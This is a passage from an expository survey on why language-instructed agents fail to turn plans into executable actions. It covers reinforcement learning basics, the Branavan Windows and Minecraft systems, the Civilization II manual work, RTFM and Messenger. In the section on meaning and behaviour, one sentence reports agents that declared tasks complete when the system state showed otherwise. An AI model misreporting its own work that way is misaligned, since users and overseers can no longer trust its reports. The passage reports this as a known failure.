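# From Short Instructions to Concrete Actions: Why Agents' Language Plans Fail in Execution

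## What a short instruction leaves out

Instruction following is the area of artificial intelligence that studies systems that carry out requests made in ordinary language. Such a system, which researchers call an agent, may be a phone assistant that operates apps, a program that books travel on websites, or a robot that clears a table. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects, and uses that feedback to adjust how it acts.

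The requests tend to be short. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning by Reading Manuals*, imagine a phone user who tells an assistant to "share my recent photo to my parents". The same user could dictate the procedure instead: open the album, pick the latest picture, press the share button, choose Messages, then find the contacts called mom and dad. Few people would keep an assistant that needed this. (Even the dictated version has a hole in it, since most messaging apps wait for a final press of "send".)

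People often vary the level of detail in their instructions. Karamcheti (2018), in *Grounding Natural Language to Goals for Abstraction, Generalization, and Interpretability*, quotes an expert forklift operator who told a trainee to "grab a pallet" and to "tilt back a little bit" within thirty seconds. "Grab a pallet" is a high-level instruction that names a goal without describing the actions needed to reach it, while "tilt back a little bit" corresponds closely to moving one lever.

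Leaving out the steps makes an instruction shorter and also helps it stay valid when conditions change. Karamcheti points out that a fixed sequence of robot actions is an unreliable translation of a command when the environment changes or has some randomness in it. Similarly, a recorded series of taps on a phone breaks as soon as an update moves the share button, but the goal of getting the photo to the parents stays the same. The level of detail also affects how much computing the agent must do. In experiments by Karamcheti, Dilip Arumugam and others, a system that inferred how detailed a command was, and planned at that level, let a robot respond within one second on 90% of the tasks. The baseline systems took more than twenty seconds on half of them.

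### States, actions and rewards

Much of this research borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by means of numerical rewards. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the standard model, the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. The model has these parts:

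- $\mathcal{S}$, the set of states, and $\mathcal{A}$, the set of actions
- $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- $r(s, a)$, the average reward for action $a$ in state $s$
- $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" refers to an assumption: the current state and action settle the probabilities of what comes next, and the earlier history adds nothing.

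The agent's half of the model is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In current systems the rule is usually a neural network. One run of a task from start to finish is an episode. The discounted sum of the rewards that follow step $t$ is the return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that the expected return goes up.

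One of Santana's toy problems shows why this takes foresight. An agent is in place A or place B, and it can move or stay. Moving from A reaches B with probability 0.8, and staying in A leads to B with probability 0.1. The only reward is 1 per step for staying in B, where there is food. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in B forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Starting from A, moving until the agent reaches B is worth about 8.8, while always staying put is worth about 4.7. Neither action gives any immediate reward in A, so the difference comes entirely from the states they lead to.

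On the phone, the state is everything true of the device, including the photos further down the album and the names in the address book. The agent gets only an observation $o$, here a picture of the current screen. Santana mentions that feeding the policy several recent observations, or letting the network carry a summary of the past, can partly compensate for the missing information. A low-level action is one the agent can execute directly, such as a tap at one position on the screen. The instruction is an extra input $x$, so the policy becomes $\pi(a \mid o, x)$.

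A natural reward would be 1 when the photo reaches both parents and 0 otherwise, but this reward is very hard to learn from. Suppose the task takes seven taps, each screen offers twenty things to tap, and only one sequence works. An agent that taps at random then succeeds, on average, once in $20^7$ (1.28 billion) attempts.

Imitation learning avoids the search by copying. A person performs the task, software records each state together with the action the person took, and the learner treats the record as a set of worked answers. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average error over the $M$ recorded pairs:

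$$\theta^* \approx \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(a_j, f(s_j, \theta))$$

Here $f$ is the policy's output, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the policy gives a high probability to what the person did. But the record covers only the states the person visited. One wrong tap puts the learner on a screen that no demonstration includes, where the next tap is more likely to be wrong too.

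### Language models

A language model, by contrast, starts with a great deal of text and no phone. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after "so long and thanks for". Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces whole passages by repeatedly picking a token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

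Developers train such a model first on enormous amounts of text, then on instructions paired with good responses, then on preferences between responses, and finally on problems with clear right answers. The text includes many how-to pages, so the model readily produces a sensible list of steps for sharing a photo.

Inside the network each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Tokens with similar meanings get embeddings that lie close together. Attention is the operation by which one embedding draws on others. van Duijn and colleagues give the usual formula:

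$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each item, and these vectors form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It multiplies an item's query with each key to score how well they match, then divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the values. If the word "photo" had scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 against the icons for the album, the camera and the calendar, the weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the album's value would contribute most to the average. When the queries come from one source, such as the screen, and the keys and values from another, such as the text, researchers call this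 cross-attention.

A language model only outputs tokens, so something else has to turn them into taps and other operations on the phone. For agents built on language models, van Duijn and colleagues call this the harness, which is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, processes the answer, calls external tools and returns the results to the model, repeating until the task is over.

### Why a plan is not yet an action

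An agent with a good list of steps and a working set of taps may still be unable to share photos. Wang and colleagues call the obstacle the semantic mismatch. Text describes goals, kinds of object and rules, while the agent handles raw observations and low-level actions. This applies to both the instruction and a manual, which describes how an environment works without saying which action to take. The researchers argue that reasoning from such texts mostly yields classes of states the agent should reach, but no particular action to take next.

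For example, the step "the recent photo is selected" corresponds to a set of states $G \subset \mathcal{S}$ in the notation above. The set contains every state of the phone in which that photo is ticked, whether the album shows three columns or five, and whether the phone is upright or sideways. Depending on the current screen, the agent may reach the set with a single tap, or it may first have to scroll or close a pop-up. A tap 540 pixels across and 1,200 down may select the photo on one screen and delete it on another, so no fixed dictionary can translate steps into taps. For each step, the agent needs a policy $\pi(a \mid o, G)$ that gets it into the set from whatever state it is in, and a way to detect that it has arrived.

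Wang and colleagues criticize earlier agents that received the instruction and the manual again at every step, used cross-attention to combine the text with the current state, and predicted an action from the result. One network had to work out the strategy and the next move together, and it output only the move. The researchers consider this route from text to action too indirect to be efficient, and their own system separates a planner, which produces the steps, from a controller, which carries them out.

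The argument concerns how hard the mapping is to learn. A single network might still learn it with enough demonstrations, but it would have to translate the instruction into taps internally, because the instruction doesn't specify them.

### Four things that can be missing

The mismatch accounts for two of the things that a short instruction lacks: the link from a word to the thing it refers to, and the link from a step to an action the agent can execute. The instruction can also leave out the steps themselves and wishes that the user never put into words. It helps to separate these four because the missing information is in a different place each time.

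The steps come from general knowledge about phones or from a manual. The user has to select a photo before the share button does anything useful. Usually more than one list of steps is correct (the agent could open Messages and attach the photo from there), but an agent that skips a step gets stuck, or stops early and leaves the photo in an unsent draft.

What a word refers to depends on what is on this particular phone. "Parents" may appear nowhere on it, and the address book may instead list mom and dad, two first names, or a single entry called "Home". "Recent" corresponds to a row of dates, and "photo" has to exclude the screenshot the user took a minute ago. Researchers call connecting words to things, states and actions "grounding". Karamcheti uses the term for the whole process of getting from language to behaviour. In the study of conversation, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, grounding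 instead means signalling whether one has understood, for instance by replying "Which one?" when asked for the box in a room with two boxes.

The information needed to turn a step into an action is in the interface. An agent may have the right plan and the right photo and still need to press "share", which on this phone is an unlabelled arrow in a corner, greyed out until the user selects something. A language model can easily write "tap Share with Parents" when no such button exists. The sentence makes sense, but it doesn't correspond to any admissible action, meaning an action that the environment accepts in its current state.

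Only the user knows the wishes that the instruction leaves out. The parents may be divorced and not want to share a thread. The newest photo may show the present the user bought for mom's birthday, and the user may have meant the photo before it. An instruction is underspecified when it is compatible with several outcomes that the user would judge differently, so the photo request is underspecified on many phones. Asking the user would often resolve the ambiguity, but Jurafsky and Martin report that current language models avoid clarification questions and therefore make wrong assumptions about what people want.

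These kinds of missing information can overlap. When an instruction says "recent," the agent may fail to link the word to the right image, or the user may have a preference they didn't state. A workable test is whether a complete view of the phone would answer the question. It would show which photo has the latest date, but it might not show which photo the user had in mind.

In training, the reward depends only on whether a photo reaches both parents. It stays at 0 if the agent omits a step, confuses two contacts or taps the wrong spot. But it is 1 if the agent sends them the picture of the birthday present, so more training on that reward would reinforce an action that spoils the surprise.

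### Meaning and behaviour

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked the older and larger question behind the word "grounding", which is how the symbols in a formal system could have meaning for the system itself and not only for the people who interpret them. Harnad's example is a learner who must acquire Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more symbols, and the learner never reaches what any of them mean. Harnad proposed connecting elementary words to the senses through internal copies of what objects project onto the sensory surfaces, and through detectors, mostly learned, for the features that distinguish one category from others. Other words could then be grounded by combining these elementary words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify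 a zebra on first seeing one.

The practical problem for agents is narrower. We can check whether the photo reaches the right two people without settling whether "parents" means anything to a phone assistant. Harnad acknowledged in a footnote that symbol grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for models of the mind, and that an AI system that performs well without intrinsic meaning doesn't need it. The same footnote adds that grounding might still improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Harnad's own test for a grounded system was also partly behavioural: whether the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. The test set motor skills aside, but an agent needs them too. An assistant could find the share button in every screenshot, describe it correctly, and still tap next to it.

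"Behaviour" has to mean what happened to the phone, not what the agent reports. Van Duijn and colleagues cite agents that declared tasks complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. Checking the phone catches such errors if someone has first written down what counts as success, but that person starts from the same short instruction as the agent.

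## Filling in the steps that the instruction does not state

In Windows 2000, you open the control panel by clicking Start, then Settings, then Control Panel. A help page may shorten this to "open control panel" because most readers know the steps. *Reading Between the Lines* (Branavan, Zettlemoyer and Barzilay, 2010) describes a system that learned to supply the missing clicks.

Earlier programs for this problem used logic to infer the steps from handwritten rules about how the environment worked. Branavan, Chen and colleagues had done without such rules a year before, in *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, but their system assumed that the text had separate words for every click.

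The 2010 system is now outdated, since a current language model can list the steps to reach the control panel. But the system began with almost no knowledge of English or Windows, so we can trace where each missing step came from.

### Words, screens and commands

The researchers call a low-level action a command. Their system had four kinds of command: left-click, right-click, double-click and type-into. A low-level instruction, such as "double click system", explicitly describes a single command, while a high-level instruction stands for one or more commands without describing any of them.

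While it works through a document, the system keeps track of a mapping state:

$$s = (\mathcal{E}, d, W)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the state of the environment, which consists of the objects visible on the screen with their labels and other properties. The document is $d$, and $W$ lists the words the system has already used. At each step, the system picks a pair $a = (c, W_a)$, where $c$ is a command and $W_a$ contains the words it interprets as describing that command. Windows executes $c$, the environment changes to $\mathcal{E}'$, and the system adds $W_a$ to $W$. The process ends when no unused words remain. The system assigns words that don't describe an action to an empty command. It can also use words out of order, which it needs to do for sentences like "Select exit after opening the File menu."

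To allow for missing steps, the researchers let $W_a$ be empty. The system can then click Start even though no word in the document corresponds to it. This makes choosing an action much harder, because any click is now allowed at any moment.

The policy that makes the choice is log-linear:

$$p(a \mid s; \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\theta \cdot \phi(s,a')}}$$

The function $\phi$ describes each candidate as a list of numbers called features, such as whether the object is in the foreground or how closely its label resembles a word in the sentence. The weights $\theta$ set how much each feature counts. Each candidate's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. These features don't help with the first click towards the control panel, because "Start" doesn't resemble any word in "open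 control panel".

### Twenty thousand ways to make three clicks

On average, the system had 27.14 commands to choose from at each step. If every step offered that many, there would be about 20,000 ($27.14^3$) sequences of three commands and about 15 million sequences of five. Five is a realistic length, since the route the system found for "open device manager" consists of five double-clicks, starting at My Computer and passing through the control panel.

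Trying every sequence of commands would have taken too long. Branavan and colleagues report on their project page that resetting Windows took about 30 seconds and each command took about one second. At that speed, testing every three-command sequence from a fresh start would take more than a week, and every five-command sequence about 16 years.

They solved this by recording what earlier clicks had done. The system keeps a partial environment model, $q(\mathcal{E}' \mid \mathcal{E}, c)$, which is in effect a list of observed transitions, each giving a state, a command, and the state that followed. The Windows interface was deterministic, so one observation was enough to learn a transition.

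Suppose the list already contains the step from the desktop to the Start menu and the step from there to a submenu showing Control Panel. When a new document begins with "open control panel", the system can check which of its roughly 27 possible commands leads, through recorded transitions, to a screen where that icon appeared. It repeats this check for each click, so it considers about 80 candidates in total instead of 20,000 sequences.

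The comparison enters the policy through what the researchers call look-ahead features. For the state that a command leads to, they measure:

- the highest reward that any known sequence through that state can reach
- the length of that sequence
- the average reward the system has received in that state, over all documents

The icon matters because the reward depends on matches between words in the instructions and the labels of the objects the system clicks. A path that ends with a click on "Control Panel" therefore looks promising for a sentence containing those words. The policy becomes $p(a \mid s; q, \theta)$, with features $\phi(s, a, q)$ that also depend on the environment model.

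Suppose, with invented weights, that the system chooses among 27 commands and scores each by adding 3 points per unit of reachable reward and subtracting 0.2 for each command on the way. Clicking Start leads to a reward of 1 in three commands, so it scores $3 - 0.6 = 2.4$. The other 26 commands lead to no known reward and score 0. The probability of choosing Start is then $e^{2.4}/(e^{2.4}+26)$, or about 0.30, compared with 0.04 for a random guess. Settings and Control Panel, the next two steps, score 2.6 and 2.8 because the remaining path gets shorter. The chance of drawing all three correctly is about 1 in 25, compared with 1 in 20,000 for random guessing. Outside training, the system always takes the most probable command instead of drawing one at random, so in this example it goes straight to the control panel.

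### The learning loop

This only works if the system has already seen the icon, so it matters a great deal how it explores. The algorithm starts with small random weights and an empty $q$, and repeats the following for every training document:

1. Reset Windows to the document's starting state.
2. Compute the features of each candidate, using the latest $q$.
3. Draw a command and its words from the policy, and execute the command.
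4. Add the observed transition to $q$, and return to step 2 until the document is finished.
5. Compute the reward $r(h)$ for the whole history $h$ of states and choices, and update the weights.

The update is a standard policy gradient:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + r(h) \sum_t \left[ \phi(s_t, a_t, q) - \sum_{a'} \phi(s_t, a', q)\, p(a' \mid s_t; q, \theta) \right]$$

The bracket compares the features of the chosen candidate with the average over all candidates. A positive reward shifts the weights towards what the system just did, and a negative one shifts them away.

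At first the clicks have little to do with the text. As the weights improve, the system spends more time in the parts of Windows that the documents are about, and $q$ fills with transitions from those parts, which makes the look-ahead features more accurate. The researchers switched these features off for the first rounds of training because they are nearly useless while $q$ is almost empty.

### What the experiment found

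Branavan and colleagues used 188 help documents from Microsoft's support site. They trained their system on 70, tuned it on 18 and tested it on the other 100. Of the test documents, 40 contained only low-level instructions, and 60 each included at least one high-level instruction, which stood for 3.11 commands on average. The training documents came from the 2009 collection, so the system had trained only on text that stated each click.

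The system that looked ahead interpreted 61.5% of the high-level instructions correctly, compared with 2.2% for the 2009 system. Looking ahead also helped on the low-level documents, where the text was explicit, raising the share of correct commands from 64.7% to 79.3%.

Whole documents were much harder, and the system got 17 of the 60 with high-level instructions entirely right. Only 42% of all commands in these documents were correct, which is lower than the score on the high-level instructions alone. The researchers explain that high-level instructions often come near the top of a page, so a failure there leaves the system on the wrong screen for everything below.

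(The scoring compared each command with a sequence that people had written out by hand. A valid route through My Computer could therefore count as an error if the annotation went through the Start menu.)

The most informative experiment changed where the environment model came from. Branavan (2012), in *Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications*, gives the results for four versions:

| Source of the environment model | High-level instructions interpreted correctly |
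|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| Random commands | 28.0% |
| Command sequences annotated by people | 49.2% |
| Commands tried while interpreting the training documents | 61.5% |

The random version was as large as the one guided by text, so the difference comes from which transitions it contained. Random clicking covers the desktop evenly, while help documents concentrate on tasks that people perform. A new document is therefore likely to describe a task similar to those already covered.

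More surprisingly, annotations did worse than trial and error. A learner that receives the correct sequences has less reason to explore, so it records fewer transitions to use when looking ahead. The annotated version did complete slightly more whole documents, 33.3% against 28.3%, but the mistakes made during trial-and-error training helped with filling in unstated steps.

Steps missing from one document could also sometimes be found in another. The researchers took 60 high-level instructions and searched other documents for low-level instructions that described the same commands. They found a full set for 33, and 29 of the resulting paraphrases were correct. For "open the network tool in control panel", the paraphrase began with "click start" and "point to settings".

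People still chose the four commands, designed the features and wrote the reward. They also built software that read the labels of buttons and menus directly from Windows, so the system never had to interpret an image. The environment model was a memory that could not generalise. The File menu opens different options in different programs, and the system could not predict the effect of a command it had never tried.

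### Preconditions from a wiki

*Learning High-Level Planning from Text* (Branavan, Kushman and colleagues, 2012) uses text that, unlike help pages, explains how a world works without giving instructions for any particular task. The world is Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools. One example sentence is "A pickaxe, which is used to harvest stone, can be made from wood." A reader can infer that a player must get wood before making a pickaxe, and make the pickaxe before harvesting stone. Having wood and having a pickaxe are preconditions, things that must be true before a goal can be reached.

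In 242 sentences from the Minecraft wiki, the researchers found 694 pairs of items that appeared in the same sentence. Only 94 of the pairs were real preconditions, and the system had to identify them. One log-linear model predicted which pairs were real, and another used those predictions to propose a sequence of sub-goals. Metric-FF, an existing planning program, then searched for the low-level actions needed to get from each sub-goal to the next.

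Metric-FF's successes and failures were the only training signal. If it could reach stone after getting a pickaxe, the system became more inclined to read the sentence as stating a precondition. The extracted relations were as accurate as those of a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples, with F-scores of 66% and 65%. (The F-score combines how many of the predicted relations are right with how many of the right ones the system found.)

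On 98 tasks, Metric-FF alone solved 40.8%. A version of the system that learned sub-goals without text solved 69.4%, and the full system solved 80.2%. Text helped mostly on the harder half of the tasks, where it raised success from 31% to 59%. The system could solve nearly all the easier tasks without it.

The wiki text narrowed the planner's search by suggesting which intermediate items to aim for, but it did not supply the rules of the game. Metric-FF needs a formal description of the game, including what each type of action requires and what it changes, and the researchers wrote that description by hand. They also wrote a table of 74 entries linking phrases such as "wooden plank" to items in the game. Even with the rules, the planner needed help with the search, since a typical task took 35 actions and allowed more than $10^{34}$ sequences.

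Even with a complete set of correct preconditions, the success rate reached only 87.1%. The researchers attribute this mainly to their simplifying assumption that each sub-goal depends only on the previous one. When a task had two separate preconditions, the system could satisfy one and lose track of the other.

### A game manual as advice

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) uses even vaguer text, the official manual of Civilization II, a strategy game about building cities and armies. The manual gives advice such as placing a city on plains or grassland with a river. This advice is useful only in some situations, and most of the manual's 2,083 sentences are irrelevant at any given moment.

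A player in these experiments controlled about 18 units with about 15 possible actions each, which gives around $10^{21}$ combinations per turn. The system chose among them by Monte Carlo search. Before every turn, it simulated 500 continuations of the game, each 20 steps long, and took the actions that had led to the best average outcome, measured as the ratio of the two players' game scores.

The manual influenced which actions the simulations tried. For each situation and candidate action, a neural network selected the most relevant sentence and labelled its words as describing an action, a state or background. It then combined those words with attributes of the game to estimate the action's value. The network learned without hand-labelled sentences. If irrigating land led to higher scores, for example, it could learn to associate that action with the word "irrigate".

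The system won 65.4% of full games against the built-in computer opponent, and the best version without text won 31.5%. The earlier conference version, *Learning to win by reading manuals in a Monte-Carlo framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2011), had reported more than 78%. The researchers later discovered that the game software crashed more often in games their systems were losing, which had inflated every win rate.

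A control experiment suggests that the manual's content explains only part of the gain from using it. The full system won 53.7% of games within the first 100 steps, compared with 26.1% for the best version without text. A third version, which received the manual with all its words shuffled, won 40.3%. Roughly half of the gain therefore remained even with meaningless text, perhaps because this version's network was larger than that of the version without text. That leaves about 13 percentage points for the meaning of the sentences. The manual also helped mainly at the start, since a system that stopped using it after 50 steps did just as well.

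Here too, people had defined the attributes of cities, units and terrain, and the kinds of features that could link them to words. They also treated each unit's choice as independent of the others, which ruled out coordinated strategies. The method needs a simulator in which mistakes do no harm. An assistant that has to share a photo, for example, can't send it 500 times to find the best recipient.

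### What language models changed

An agent can now start with much of the knowledge that these systems struggled to learn. The kind of text used for pretraining often covers the route to the control panel, the order of Minecraft tools and sensible places to found a city. A language model can combine such knowledge from thousands of pages, and it doesn't need a table that lists "cobblestone" as a kind of stone.

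The model cannot have read about everything in its environment. A setting in an app may have moved last week, and a company's internal software may have no public documentation. The control panel problem also still occurs in a modern form. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, lists "hidden operation blindness" among their failures, in which the correct action requires an operation that stays invisible until another action reveals it.

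In *GUI Knowledge Bench*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested vision-language models on questions about 292 applications. They distinguish knowing a procedure from knowing what a particular control does and what effect an interaction will have. A model may know that it must select a photo before sharing it, but not that a long press selects one in this album.

Researchers have responded by reintroducing something very close to $q$. *UI-KOBE* (2026) describes an agent that explores a mobile app and stores the transitions it observes as a graph. *WebNavigator* (2026) does the same for websites, so the agent can find a page by finding a path through the graph. In *Not All Graphs Are Maps*, Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a graph helps on 84 tasks in six Android apps. The agent only had to reach the right screen, not carry out the final action. A graph built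 by automatic exploration raised the success rate from 52.4% to 58.3% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for operating interfaces, and from 59.5% to 71.4% for the general model Qwen-VL-Max.

These gains are five and ten additional tasks, and neither model is among the strongest of 2026, so the gains may not carry over to better agents. But Orsini and colleagues' explanation matches the Windows result. A large graph from random exploration can miss the screens that users ask for, while a small one with direct routes to those screens can be very useful. Their explorer works through the app before any instruction arrives, whereas the 2010 system used help documents to determine where to look.

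Pretraining can also supply wrong steps. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, asked a 7-billion-parameter language model which items each Minecraft item requires. The model left out some requirements and invented items that don't exist. When they told it that a plan had failed and asked for a correction, it often repeated the same errors.

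Their agent, XENON, therefore keeps the requirements in a separate graph and revises them with ordinary code. Whenever it obtains an item, it replaces the model's guess with the materials that the game consumed. Failures are harder to interpret because the agent doesn't learn whether it lacked a material or, for example, tried to craft something that it should have smelted. XENON counts successes $S$ and failures $F$ for each action and item, and rules an action out once $F \geq S + x_0$, where $x_0$ is a tolerance for bad luck. With $x_0 = 2$, two failed attempts to craft an iron ingot and no successes would rule out crafting it. Once mining, crafting and smelting have all been ruled out for an item, XENON treats its list of materials as wrong. It then makes a new list based on similar items that it has already obtained, and tries the actions again.

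Lee and colleagues report that this also worked when they changed the game's rules. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes about ordinary Minecraft, but under altered rules even a model that had memorized the wiki perfectly would give the wrong steps.

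## Matching the words of a manual to what the agent observes

The rules of an environment can also change every time the agent enters it. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduces a game like this, Read to Fight Monsters, in which the agent gets a new manual every episode. The Minecraft and Civilization systems played in worlds with fixed rules, so with enough trial and error they could have learned the same facts without any text. In RTFM, facts about goblins or swords don't carry over from one episode to the next, so the agent has to learn how to use a manual.

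### "Defeat the Order of the Forest"

The game takes place on a grid with two monsters and two weapons. The agent picks up a weapon by moving onto its cell, and it can carry only one at a time. Moving onto a monster's cell starts a fight. Beating the right monster earns a reward of 1, and losing the game earns −1.

In one episode, the instruction is "Defeat the Order of the Forest". This names a team, but the grid only shows a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The agent has to get from one to the other:

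1. According to the manual, the Order of the Forest consists of the goblin, the jaguar and the lynx.
2. The grid contains a goblin, so the goblin is the target, and it is a fire monster.
3. According to the manual, fanatical and shimmering weapons defeat fire monsters.
4. The grid contains a fanatical sword, so the agent needs the sword.
5. The agent must reach the sword and then the goblin, without touching the bat on the way.

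The agent has to reason back and forth between the manual and the grid, as neither is enough alone. The bat and the hammer are distractions. Arcane weapons do work on poison monsters, so an agent that attacks the bat with the hammer applies a correct rule to the wrong team and loses. In this episode, a trained agent had the sword by frame 5, dodged the bat in frame 10 and beat the goblin in frame 11.

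Before each episode, the software randomly assigns monsters to teams and sets which weapons beat which element. It then generates a manual describing these rules, with the sentences in random order. There are more than 2 million possible sets of rules, and the researchers tested their agents on sets that never occurred in training. An agent that had memorised "use the fanatical sword on goblins" would soon lose, because the next goblin might be a cold goblin on another team.

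### How txt2π combines the manual and the grid

The researchers' network, txt2π, extends an earlier method known as FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation. FiLM lets a text adjust how a network processes an image. The network represents the image, or here the grid, as a stack of channels, and each channel holds one number per cell. The text enters as a single vector $x_{\text{text}}$, from which FiLM computes a multiplier and an offset for every channel:

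$$\gamma_{\text{text}} = W_\gamma x_{\text{text}} + b_\gamma, \qquad \beta_{\text{text}} = W_\beta x_{\text{text}} + b_\beta$$

$$V_{\text{vis}} = \text{ReLU}\big((1 + \gamma_{\text{text}}) * \text{Conv}(X_{\text{vis}}) + \beta_{\text{text}}\big)$$

$X_{\text{vis}}$ is the grid, Conv is a convolution, which combines each cell with its neighbours, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The network learns the weights $W$ and $b$ in training.

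Suppose one channel has the value 0.8 at the fanatical sword and another has 0.8 at the arcane hammer. If the text produces a $\gamma$ of 1 for the sword's channel and −1 for the hammer's, and the offsets are zero, the sword's value doubles to 1.6 and the hammer's drops to 0. The later parts of the network then respond only to the sword.

But the text vector can produce these multipliers only if it already reflects that the target is a fire monster, information that appears on the grid. With FiLM alone, the network condenses the whole manual into one vector before the grid influences it, so the vector must hold the rules for every element.

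txt2π therefore adds the same operation in the other direction, so that the grid also adjusts the text:

$$V_{\text{text}} = \text{ReLU}\big((1 + \Gamma_{\text{vis}}) * u + B_{\text{vis}}\big), \qquad u = W x_{\text{text}} + b$$

Here $u$ is the text vector after a learned linear step, and $\Gamma_{\text{vis}}$ and $B_{\text{vis}}$ are convolutions of the grid, with separate values for each cell. The text features at the goblin's cell can therefore differ from those at the bat's. The layer outputs the sum $V = V_{\text{vis}} + V_{\text{text}}$ and a summary $s$ containing the largest value of each channel across the grid.

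The network stacks five of these layers and recomputes attention over the manual's words before each one. One query comes from the goal and can retrieve the sentence about the Order of the Forest. Another query is the summary $s$ from the previous layer. Once a layer has identified the fire goblin, this query can retrieve the sentence about fire monsters. The trained network's attention weights roughly fit this account. The goal's query consistently focused on the clause about the team to attack, while the other queries focused on words near monsters and weapon types, particularly those present on the grid.

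### Winning half the games without choosing a weapon

In the simplest variant of RTFM, the monsters stand still, each team has one monster, and each element has one effective type of weapon. On a 6×6 grid with unseen rules, txt2π won 83% of games, FiLM won 49%, and a plain convolutional network that received the text as extra input won 25%.

Zhong and colleagues also removed parts of txt2π one at a time: the attention from the goal, the attention from the grid, and the grid's adjustment of the text. Each reduced version had a 49% win rate on unseen rules. These versions often learned to pick up a random item and then attack the correct monster, which wins about half the time when there are two weapons to choose from. FiLM's identical win rate suggests that it did the same. The plain network's 25% is what an agent would get by guessing both the weapon and the monster.

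A policy that wins half its games is hard to improve by small changes. To do better, the agent has to connect the goblin's element to a sentence in the manual and that sentence to an item on the grid, and getting only part of this right may not win any more games. Even txt2π may sometimes have got stuck winning about half its games. Its win rate had a standard deviation of 21 points across five training runs. Four runs at about 93% and one at 49% would produce roughly the same average and spread.

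### Training on easier games first

The full game has monsters that chase the agent, teams with several members, several effective weapon types per element, and manuals built from a larger set of human-written sentence templates. A monster moves towards the agent 60% of the time and at random otherwise.

When the researchers trained txt2π directly on this version, it won 23% of games, about as many as an agent would win by guessing. They then tried a curriculum, training on easier versions first and adding one difficulty at a time. An agent that first mastered the simplest variant reached 40% on the full game. Adding a stage with moving monsters raised this to 43%, and adding another with larger teams raised it to 65%. The whole sequence took 250 million frames of play.

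These percentages are for the rules used in training. On unseen rules, the agents won between 43% and 55% of games, depending on the size of the grids they trained and played on, with standard deviations of 13 to 27 points. In the simplest variant, the agents had done about equally well on familiar and unseen rules, so txt2π probably memorised some of the training material when the game became harder. Human players could solve the full game consistently. The weaker agents sometimes picked up the wrong item or fled the monsters until time ran out.

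### A manual that shares no words with the screen

RTFM makes one part of the problem easy because each cell of the grid contains text. A goblin appears to the agent as the word "goblin", exactly as in the manual. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, removed this direct match in a game called Messenger.

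The agent in Messenger has to pick up a message and carry it to a goal while avoiding enemies. Entities such as a mage, a thief or a plane serve as the message, goal and enemies, and their roles change between games. The manual describes these roles in sentences written by crowdworkers, for example "the top-secret paperwork is in the crook's possession". On the grid, however, the thief is an arbitrary symbol with no connection to the word "thief", let alone to "crook" or "mugger".

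The agent has to learn these connections from rewards alone. It gets 0.5 for picking up the message, 1 for delivering it, and −1 for touching an enemy or reaching the goal without the message.

Some connections are easier to learn because of which entities appear together. Take four games that use the plane, the thief, the ferry and the queen, leaving out a different one each time, and three games that all use the mage, the sword and the orb. This table counts the games in which a word appears in the manual while a symbol appears on the grid:

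| Word | ① plane | ② thief | ③ ferry | ④ queen | ⑤ mage | ⑥ sword | ⑦ orb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plane" | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "thief" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "mage" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| "sword" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(The agent sees the symbols but not the names next to them.)

"Plane" appears most often with symbol ①, so the agent could match them by counting, without moving. The rows for "mage" and "sword" are identical, so counting can't tell them apart. But if the mage has the message according to the manual, and the agent receives 0.5 when it walks onto symbol ⑤, then symbol ⑤ must be the mage.

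Hanjie and colleagues included two kinds of game in the training set: games in which the combinations of entities varied, and games in which the same entities always appeared together. They also tested a baseline that matched words to symbols only by counting. In the easiest stage, the baseline won 97% of the training games with varied combinations and 51% of those with fixed combinations. When the entities could move, it won 85% and 22%, respectively.

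### EMMA and the two mages

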